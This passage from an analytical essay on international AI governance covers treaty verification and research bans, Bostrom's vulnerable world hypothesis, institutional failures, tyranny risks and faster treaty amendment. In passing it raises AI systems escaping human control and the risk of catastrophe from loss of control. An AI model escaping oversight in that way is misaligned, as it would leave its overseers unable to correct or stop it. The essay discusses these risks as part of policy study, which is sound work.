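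A country could keep its promises about chips and still make its AI more capable by finding better ways to train it. At the rate of improvement assumed above, in a little over four years 16 chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. A hidden cluster that was harmless when the treaty began would then be dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

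They propose restricting the research as well. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so governments could keep track of many of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. These methods would probably catch a large company that kept working as before, but would be much less likely to catch a small team in a military laboratory.

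AI agents have made a ban on AI research harder to enforce. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that running existing models would do much to advance AI research. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks on their own. Governments would therefore have to monitor how existing models are used as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues warn that this might become impossible. The research ban is probably the least reliable part of their plan, and it becomes less reliable the longer governments wait.

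### Two governments deciding for everyone

Under the draft, the United States and China could change the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can act quickly, and that without an agreement, control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. That is a good argument for an agreement, but it does not justify giving nearly 200 countries no vote. An AI treaty could borrow the Montreal Protocol's requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries for major changes, and leave urgent technical changes to the council.

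The treaty would also require governments to monitor researchers and inspect private computers, which would give them more power over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. These safeguards would protect people much better in a country with independent courts than in one without them.

### Benefits forgone

A halt could delay new medicines and economic growth. The draft reduces this delay by letting people keep using existing models and by allowing research on specialised AI, with exemptions from the training limits for uses such as medicine. But some of the benefits would come from more capable general-purpose models, which the draft would not allow.

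Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies losing the benefits of more advanced AI during a halt. But the case for a halt depends on how much it would reduce that chance. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent one in twenty of these deaths. A 20-year halt would then mean 60 million more deaths. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, on average. The one-in-twenty and one-point figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out future generations, who would add greatly to the case for a halt. It also leaves out the chance that the treaty fails and a secret project builds superintelligence anyway, in which case the world would have given up the benefits and still faced the danger.

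## Are strong international institutions necessary to avoid catastrophe?

The world can avoid some catastrophes without strong international institutions. It got through the Cuban missile crisis before Washington and Moscow had a hotline. It is more plausible that the world needs such institutions to stay safe for centuries, as new technologies keep bringing new dangers. Many people who doubt that strong institutions are necessary, even over centuries, still accept that some institutions improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe.

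### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough, almost anyone could have destroyed a city.

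The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three parts. States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. The world has no dependable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too.

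Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half, lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of danger.

| Danger | Example | What would prevent devastation |
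|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials | Extremely effective policing everywhere, plus global governance if some states refuse |
| Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | Whoever strikes first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| Many people each do a little harm | Warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, plus stronger policing if the harm is hard to observe |
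| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution from everyone able to use the technology |

A race to build superintelligent AI could resemble the first-strike example. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. In the case of the hidden flaw, however, even governments that cooperated perfectly would go ahead if they wrongly believed the technology was safe.

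### Why Bostrom rules out other answers

Bostrom turns to policing and global governance because he finds the alternatives inadequate. Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments could instead slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*. But if destroying things remains easier than protecting them, this would only delay a catastrophe.

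Changing people's motives does little when a few attackers are enough to devastate the world. Halving the number of potential attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of that is about 6 per cent. Bostrom similarly expects a halving to reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Better motives would help more between states, since a first strike would be much less tempting if the superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

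He also thinks waiting for a clear warning is risky. Negotiations can take decades, but a laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions.

This is a good argument for being able to act together, but it does not quite show that the world needs international institutions. Bostrom defines strong global governance as the ability to reliably solve the most serious problems between states, so almost any arrangement that did this would count. He accepts that a single superpower could provide it by becoming dominant enough to impose safety measures on everyone else.

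The conclusion is also about a general ability to handle whatever technology comes out of the urn. For particular dangers, he suggests narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. A good map would make narrow measures more useful, but governments would still have to agree to act on it.

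### Keeping the risk low for good

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord (2022), in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*, an essay in the chapter *A New Uncertainty Complex* of the UN Development Programme's main report, argues that international institutions must provide much of this security because the risks cross borders. He compares today's dangers to fires. Humanity has to put them out, but it also needs the equivalent of fire brigades and safety codes, because it would not get a second chance.

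The institution Ord has in mind would need excellent forecasters and the trust of people in many countries. It would have to get nations to accept unequal burdens, and keep their support for generations, as a constitution does. Ord admits that there is currently not enough support for this.

The risk of existential catastrophe in each century has to be very low because it accumulates. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six. If it stayed that high in every century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 84 per cent, according to Jebari and Adler (2025) in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. Even at 1 per cent a century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe, according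 to *What is existential security?*, an online summary of Ord's ideas. This is because the risks in each century (1 per cent, 0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on) never add up to more than 10 per cent.

The calculation shows that the risk has to keep falling or reach an extremely low level, but not that institutions must be the cause. Ord mentions, for example, that humanity might run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

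*To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, a response to his essay, objects that trust has to grow from communities rather than political elites. That is reasonable. Maine's lobster fishers, for example, followed rules they had helped to write, but a community cannot inspect another country's missiles or data centres.

### Is global governance coming anyway?

Jebari and Adler, writing for the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, argue that a *world system of governance* is likely to emerge and would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. They mean a set of global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with authority that states accept, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a closely connected union of sovereign states or a single world state.

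Three schools of international relations offer arguments for stronger international institutions. Realists think states mainly seek security. Some argue that nuclear weapons give every state more reason to accept a common authority, because they let even a small state destroy a large one. Daniel Deudney, for example, proposes that several separate authorities should have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Constructivists think ideas and identities shape what states do. The constructivist Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations will keep struggling for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it, and guesses that this will take about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to strengthen one another until war becomes practically impossible, as it has within the EU.

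Such a system would reduce risk partly by removing the pressure to build weapons in a hurry. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tonnes of smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help much. The US government already has reason to protect about 4 per cent of humanity, he argues, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit comes from changing how states treat each other. This is convincing, although their definition of the system already includes success in preventing wars.

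Their prediction is much weaker. They draw mostly on thinkers who expect the world to unite but disagree about why. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, believes that states will never entrust their survival to institutions and that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the rest. Jebari and Adler point out that trade grew from 25 to 63 per cent of world GDP between 1972 and 2022, but nearly all of that growth came before the 2008 financial crisis. UNDP's 2022 report described rapid democratic backsliding over the previous decade. Even if a world system of governance is coming, it may take centuries, while many forecasts put transformative AI only years away.

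### Changes that nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a slower kind of loss, in which competition produces a future that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls this an *evolutionary future*. Farming spread in a similar way. It fed more people on the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Most people would probably not have chosen this change, but competition spread it across nearly the whole world. In a future economy of digital minds, competition might similarly favour minds that work harder and care about little else.

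An evolutionary future could be prevented by a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a defensive advantage so large that a community could safely ignore its rivals. Assadi calculates the lowest sensible estimate of the chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humanity survives, by multiplying the chances that each of these will be missing, given that the others are. Someone who gives each an even chance of existing would get 12.5 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident of avoiding an evolutionary future, they would have to think each one almost 80 per cent likely.

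The calculation assumes that nothing else could stop competition from shaping the future. Assadi also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

Coordination does not always require a central power. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. But lasting rules like these are an institution, so Alanya is evidence against the need for a world government, not against the need for institutions.

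### A technical fix or better defences

A technical fix might make dangerous AI easy to avoid. If engineers found a safety method that also made advanced AI cheaper or more useful, companies would adopt it out of self-interest, much as countries now build solar panels. The method would have to arrive before the danger and work for every developer able to cause a catastrophe. If it delayed a product by even a few months, a company in a race would be tempted to skip it, so someone would have to require it and check that companies used it. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner could also help an owner who wanted to start a war.

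Technology might also help governments trust each other. Assadi discusses proposals for states to deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or to jointly build machines that enforce it. But a rival's engineers could hide a flaw in such a machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software that appeared to check nuclear warheads correctly but secretly did not. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have got credit for dismantling fakes. In any case, a treaty with deposits is an institution, although it might need only a small organisation.

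People can often use defensive technologies such as vaccines and air filters without an enemy's cooperation. But these defences need to be cheap enough to keep up with attacks, and they need to reach poor countries as well as rich ones. Jebari and Adler point out that countries hoarded tests and protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, so spreading defences widely may take an international institution. Uneven defences can also be dangerous. Assadi warns that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world.

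### One dominant power

A state or coalition could enforce safety alone if it became far stronger than everyone else. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world GDP from about 1 to 15 per cent, according to Assadi, and a similar change could take a country from about 15 to 95 per cent. AI might give one country such a lead, but only if its rivals could not quickly copy the technology.

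They would also have to be unable to defend themselves with nuclear weapons. North Korea's GDP is about a twentieth of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it much more influence than a country with such a small economy would usually have. Even a monopoly may not be enough, since the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

A single dominant state would not need an international institution, though it would need a very capable government. A dominant coalition would need lasting rules about who decides and who pays, so it would be an international institution with fewer members. In both cases, everyone else would have little protection if the dominant power became oppressive.

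### Mutual deterrence

Deterrence has a better record than the other alternatives, at least between nuclear powers. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each strike back after a surprise attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Neither could expect to gain by attacking first, and this did not depend on a treaty.

But deterrence works only if a country can identify its attacker, the attacker wants to survive, and enough weapons remain to retaliate. It cannot stop an accident, a suicidal terrorist or an AI system that has escaped human control. It can also weaken without anyone intending it. Bostrom cites research suggesting that better sensors, AI and drones threaten smaller nuclear arsenals. He also quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If so,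 the Soviet deterrent was less secure than most strategists believed.

For AI, deterrence would mean threatening to sabotage or attack a rival's project before it gave the rival a decisive advantage. Each government would need to know how far the other's project had progressed, and both would need a similar idea of what would provoke an attack. A training run is harder to detect than a missile test, and a government that misjudged one could start a war. Deterrence can begin without institutions, but institutions that provided inspections, a hotline and agreed limits would make it much safer by making these mistakes less likely.

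### Restraint and luck

Countries with very different governments regulate human cloning in similar ways, as Assadi notes, even though no world authority makes them do so. This kind of restraint is easiest when breaking it brings little military or economic gain. It also depends on everyone who could break it. UNDP mentions the scientist who caused alarm by editing the genes of twin babies. Suppose ten AI developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking an informal limit in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 40 per cent.

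A few states might keep up their restraint for longer. If they do so because each knows the rule and expects the others to follow it, they already have a weak institution. But if their restraint depends only on the current leaders being cautious, the next election or coup could end it.

The world can avoid catastrophe by luck, and may already have done so. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low, which would mean deterrence deserves more of the credit. But if Kennedy was right, our survival so far gives us little reason to expect to survive the next crisis.

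### Would liberty and faster progress protect people better?

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that political liberty and rapid progress offer better protection than a powerful global state. It assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus. With more inventors working at once, an antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or alongside it. If it comes later, faster progress shortens the wait.

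A regulator might block antidotes by mistake, and bans mostly restrain peaceful users. If the UN banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium, power companies would obey, but North Korea might not. The essay adds that governments may not use their power to solve a problem, since many of them subsidise fossil fuels.

The argument about speed applies only to the steps that get faster. Suppose scientists need four years to find an antidote and governments need two more to distribute it. If research goes twice as fast but distribution does not, the wait falls from six years to four, rather than to three. That is an improvement, but it does not help if the harm comes within weeks. There may also be no antidote. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may never be possible.

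A reader's reply to the essay says that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only against a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. This is a little too narrow, because he also says the world would need it to be able to deal generally with inventions that make mass destruction easy. But he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers. The essay accepts that international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of the most dangerous technologies could help. So the two sides disagree mainly about an all-powerful global state, and much less about narrower institutions.

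### One danger or many

The alternatives to strong international institutions look much better against one danger than against a long series. Suppose some mixture of deterrence, restraint and luck gives the world a 90 per cent chance of surviving each dangerous technology. Its chance of surviving ten is 35 per cent. If institutions raised the chance for each technology to 97 per cent, the chance of surviving all ten would be 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how institutions could make a large difference without being necessary. Institutions would be necessary for lasting safety only if nothing else could reduce the risk enough, and a permanent advantage for defence over attack might reduce it enough.

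The first dangerous AI systems may arrive well before any strong global institution. The world would then have to rely at first mostly on technical safety work, deterrence and the restraint of a few companies and governments, even if it needed much stronger institutions later.

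## Why might strong institutions still fail, or make things worse?

Strong institutions might be necessary for avoiding catastrophe but not sufficient. They can also do harm themselves, and if a global institution became oppressive, people might have no way to escape it.

### Four conditions for safety

Suppose the world stays safe only if it has capable institutions, the political will to use them, technical means of making AI safe, and no disastrous accident before the rest is ready. If each of these is 80 per cent likely and none affects the others, the chance of having all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, as are the variations in the table.

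| Assumption | Chance of safety |
|---|---|
| All four conditions 80% likely | 41% |
| Institutions certain | 51% |
| Institutions 20% likely | 10% |
| All four 80% likely, plus a 20% chance of safety by another route | 53% |
| All four depend partly on great-power relations | 56% |
| All four hold together or fail together | 80% |

Perfect institutions raise the chance of safety only to 51 per cent, because the other three conditions can still fail. Weak institutions cut the chance to 10 per cent. So institutions can matter enormously even if perfecting them would leave the world with only about an even chance of survival. Their value also depends on the other conditions. If technical means of making AI safe were only 20 per cent likely, perfect institutions would raise the chance of safety from 10 to just 13 per cent.

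The world might also stay safe for some other reason, such as dangerous AI being much harder to build than people expect. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this when the four conditions are not all met, it adds a fifth of the remaining 59 per cent, raising the total chance of safety to about 53 per cent. Institutions are then not strictly necessary, though they still help a great deal.

The conditions probably affect each other. Suppose there is a two in three chance that the great powers get on well, which makes each condition 95 per cent likely, and a one in three chance that they are hostile, which makes each 50 per cent likely. Each condition is still 80 per cent likely overall, but the chance of having all four rises to 56 per cent because failures tend to occur together. One condition can also make another less likely. If governments build capable institutions only after a disaster,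 the world is less likely to have both good institutions and no early accident. If those two conditions occurred together as rarely as possible, the chance of having all four would fall to 38 per cent.

A backup safeguard is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Two independent safeguards that each fail 20 per cent of the time both fail only 4 per cent of the time, but if they always fail together, the second adds nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that essential institutions could fail together if they came to rely on the same AI models or infrastructure. They also warn against estimating every danger by multiplying the same list of factors. For instance, a method of keeping AI under control may not stop a criminal from doing great harm with a system that works as its designers intended.

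### Powerful bodies that failed anyway

A powerful institution can still fail because it doesn't know enough. Canada had full legal control of its cod fishery but misjudged how many fish there were. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, so even an all-powerful regulator could not order developers to use one.

Governments may also overestimate what they know. According to *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), AI incidents are less likely to become public in countries with better digital government services. These countries may have fewer failures or just less visible ones. The link is statistically weak in the main analysis, and the paper presents it only as a plausibility test. Still, a regulator that sees few incidents should check whether it would notice others if they happened.

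Other institutions are good at the wrong job. The US tax authority audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and these audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) trace the problem partly to software that opens these cases automatically, because the tax returns are simple enough for fixed rules, while rich people's returns are more complicated. An AI agency could make a similar mistake by concentrating on computing power, which is fairly easy to measure, while developers find ways to make small models dangerous.

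*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The American aviation regulator had decades of experience and the power to ground any airliner in the country, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Boeing asked to leave a new flight-control program out of the pilots' manual, and the regulator agreed without knowing how powerful Boeing had made the program. The program contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. AI regulators also depend on developers for much of what they know.

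AI companies have good reason to seek this kind of influence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive pressure and from governance failure at 14 to 17 per cent if current practices continue. According to the paper, the two risks are connected because competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage, which tempts it to press for weaker rules or offer to regulate itself instead.

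A capable body can also act too late. The World Health Organization learned of an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 and had the power to declare an international emergency, but did not do so until August. By then more than 900 people had died, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. Better detection does not always solve this problem. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used an AI model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for responding.

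### The corridor between two kinds of state

The most worrying possibility is that a strong institution becomes oppressive. Bullock and colleagues think free societies survive in a narrow corridor, an idea they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between the *absent Leviathan*, a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, and the *despotic Leviathan*, a state strong enough to suppress its own society. Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. The corridor is narrow because governments and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

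*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of state and society in twelve countries over time. India, Britain and the United States end inside the corridor, with India scoring about 8 for society and 8.5 for the state. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with about 3.2 for each. These results match Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but the models were probably trained on their book, so this is weak evidence that the theory is right.

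AI could push a country towards despotism by making people easier to watch. A government can regulate only what it can measure, which is why governments keep birth registers and require financial reports. At present, police mostly look at camera footage after someone reports a crime. AI could analyse every camera feed continuously and cheaply, so a government could punish minor offences that it now overlooks.

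Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement". Their example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police can decide when to punish it. Bullock and colleagues think it would be draconian to hold human drivers to the standard that regulators applied to the software. The example is mild, since cars that always stop are probably safer. They also expect strict enforcement to expose bad laws and encourage lawmakers to reform them. But that helps only where citizens can pressure lawmakers, and a dictator may want perfect enforcement because the laws are bad.

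Bullock and colleagues suggest that the greatest concern may be the concentration of control. Rulers have always needed many officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out half-heartedly. If obedient AI systems did this work, a handful of people might be able to run a state without anyone else's cooperation.

AI could also weaken the state. People could use it to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow, and insurgents could use it to organise. Billions of AI agents might generate more activity than any government could monitor. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI has a kind of power that does not come from law or the state, and that governments will therefore become less and less able to control it.

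Earlier digital technology has had both effects. Electronic payments helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options. Bullock and colleagues describe ways that AI could push a society out of the corridor but do not measure them, so it is unclear which push is stronger. The answer probably depends largely on whether governments or private groups get the best systems first. The two dangers are also connected, since people who have lived through disorder may welcome a despot who promises to end it.

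### When governments no longer need people

A government can stop serving its people without a coup or an AI rebellion. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things better, companies and governments will face pressure to rely on people less, and those that resist will lose out to those that don't. The paper calls this process *gradual disempowerment*.

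Some historical evidence supports the argument. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment made democracy more likely, because industrial workers could organise more easily and were harder to suppress. Their strikes worked by halting production, which workers could no longer do if AI had already replaced them.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on oil revenue have less reason to look after their citizens, and that the same would be true of governments living on AI taxes. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly untrue of the last two. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) notes a better-known exception, Norway, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a national fund, which plausibly benefits most of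 its citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil. If the comparison holds, the institutions that share the gains from AI need to be in place before governments stop depending on workers.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and other capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and could ask a truthful AI system whether they were about to lose it. The essay's guess is that if engineers learn to make AI do what people want, extreme concentration of power in a few people is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power. This is a good objection to the idea that all humans would lose control, but most people could still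 lose power to those few.

The essay also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people would organise, resist and perhaps change what gets built. That seems right for the early stages. But if people's bargaining power comes from their work, resistance gets harder the longer they wait, and each step may look too minor to fight over.

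The argument matters for international institutions because governments run them. A treaty body could carry out its members' wishes perfectly while those governments cared less and less about their citizens.

### Could a global institution become a tyranny?

People can flee an oppressive country, or compare it with freer ones and demand change, and rival countries may outcompete or defeat it. A world government would face none of these outside pressures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one could emerge from a single dominant power, or from an agreement between the major powers to manage explosive technological progress. With no competitors, and with AI to help enforce its constitution, it might last for an extremely long time.

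AI might also remove the internal threats to a dictatorship. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, cite economist Bryan Caplan's concern that AI surveillance and life extension could let dictators keep power for a very long time. Surveillance would help them find dissidents, and life extension would postpone the succession struggles that often weaken such regimes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". "Infinitely" is surely too strong, since leaders can still quarrel and systems can still break, but even a few centuries of tyranny would be terrible.

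Nobody knows the real figures, but a rough calculation shows why a long-lived global authority would need extremely reliable safeguards against tyranny. Suppose the authority cut the chance of human extinction this century from 10 to 5 per cent, but had a one in 1,000 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of tyranny would be about 9.5 per cent, so the authority would not be worth the risk to anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is more than about half as bad as extinction. If the yearly chance were one in 10,000, the total would be only about 1 per cent, and the authority would be worth the risk even to someone who thought the two equally bad.

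Most proposals for governing AI are far more modest than a world government. An agency that inspects data centres and reports to its members has no police or army. The danger of oppression increases with an institution's powers, and would be greatest under the near-total surveillance that Bostrom considers for a world in which anyone could cause mass destruction. Barrett and Schmidt add that bad institutions tend to be bad at everything. A corrupt elite that exists to enrich itself would probably also handle pandemics and dangerous technology poorly, so people might be oppressed without being any safer.

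### Checks, divided power and emergencies

Checks and balances are the usual answer to the risk of oppression, and the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi shows that they can restrain even the Security Council. The Council put Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the UN's terrorism blacklist in 2001. In *Kadi*, the European Court of Justice ruled in his favour, based on his rights to property, a hearing and judicial review. According to *Falling Short* (Tzanakopoulos, 2013), this was the first time a court had forced governments to disobey the sanctions. The Council then created the office of an ombudsperson, who could investigate cases and recommend removing people from the list. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a recommendation, according to the Charity & Security Network.

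The checks worked, but Kadi waited 11 years, and the pressure came from a court outside the UN. A world government that controlled every court would have to create a check on itself and then obey it. Barrett and Schmidt argue that free societies are less likely to lock in one set of values permanently and are better at learning from experiments. That is a reason to protect national courts, elections and a free press, even when they slow down a global institution.

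Another answer is to divide authority, so that one body inspects, another decides and a third can overrule them both. This makes it harder for any single group to take control of everything, but it also leaves gaps. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh compare global AI safety to a barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest plank allows, because weak regulation in one country can endanger the rest.

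Giving everyone a loyal AI system would spread power more widely still, but individuals could lose influence even as their own tools improved. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a company can design its AI systems to work together, while those of millions of individuals pursue different goals and may struggle to coordinate. The essay concludes that technology alone would not protect people and that they would still need some kind of Leviathan. If so, a society cannot avoid the despotic side of the corridor simply by keeping its institutions weak.

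Weakness may even lead to abuse, because a body without adequate powers may improvise them in a crisis. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) finds that the Security Council, WHO and the EU have all responded to major crises by stretching their authority and infringing people's or states' rights. Vabulas (2020), reviewing Kreuder-Sonnen's book *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, describes how the Council in effect ruled by decree after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and became a global legislator.

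Emergency powers can outlast the crisis that prompted them. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO warned travellers away from affected places without waiting for governments' consent. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen (2014), in *WHO decides on the exception?*, argue that this response helped WHO gain permanent emergency powers, which it used in the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Critics then accused it of overreacting, which may be one reason it was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola in 2014.

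The argument about weakness fits WHO better than it fits the Security Council. The Council was already the UN's most powerful body when it expanded its authority in 2001, so giving an institution ample powers in advance does not guarantee that it will stay within them.

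## How could the gap between institutions and technology be narrowed?

Governments can make rules faster, use AI to help make and check the rules, or slow AI down. Making rules faster has the best record, but mostly where governments already have a treaty to amend. AI tools are promising but have rarely been tested in diplomacy. Slowing AI down would give every institution more time, but a government that slows its own companies has to worry that its rivals will pull ahead.

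| Approach | How it narrows the gap | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster institutions | Less time between a warning and a rule | Decades of shipping amendments | Governments give up some of their power to block changes |
| AI tools | Earlier warnings, quicker bargaining, cheaper checks | Experiments, and companies' monitoring of their own users | Dependence on the companies that governments want to regulate |
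| Slower or redirected technology | More time before a dangerous capability arrives | A few short delays by single companies | Later benefits and a smaller lead over rivals |

### Rules that take effect unless states object

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, also struggled to update its rules quickly in the 1960s. Amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the members. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none came into force because too few governments accepted them, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

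In 1974 governments wrote a new convention that treats silence as consent, a procedure called *tacit acceptance*. Members have two years to object to a technical amendment, though a committee can shorten this period to one year. The amendment fails only if more than a third of members object, or if the objectors are countries whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months after the objection period ends. Most amendments now take 18 to 24 months to come into force.

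In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. IMO members adopted new rules for such ferries in April 1988. According to i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as amended*, the rules came into force on 22 October 1989, about 31 months after the disaster.

Governments can still refuse changes under this procedure. The convention's text, as i-law reproduces it, exempts any government that objects to a technical amendment and requires explicit acceptance for changes to the main articles. IMO cannot enforce the rules itself, but a country can stop an unsafe foreign ship from leaving its ports. A country could similarly keep an unsafe AI model off its market, though it could not stop people from using the model elsewhere.

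An AI treaty could copy tacit acceptance, but it would be hard to adapt the rule that weighs countries' objections by shipping tonnage. If governments counted computing power instead, the United States could block any amendment alone and China could not, because the United States has well over half of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. China would be very unlikely to sign such a treaty, so negotiators would need another formula, such as the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities of developed and developing countries.

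Tacit acceptance also applies only after members have adopted an amendment. In October 2025, after heavy American pressure, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions.

### Technical bodies and voluntary standards

Governments can also save time by leaving the details to a smaller body. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove. This lets the council issue new rules for pilots and engineers without a diplomatic conference.

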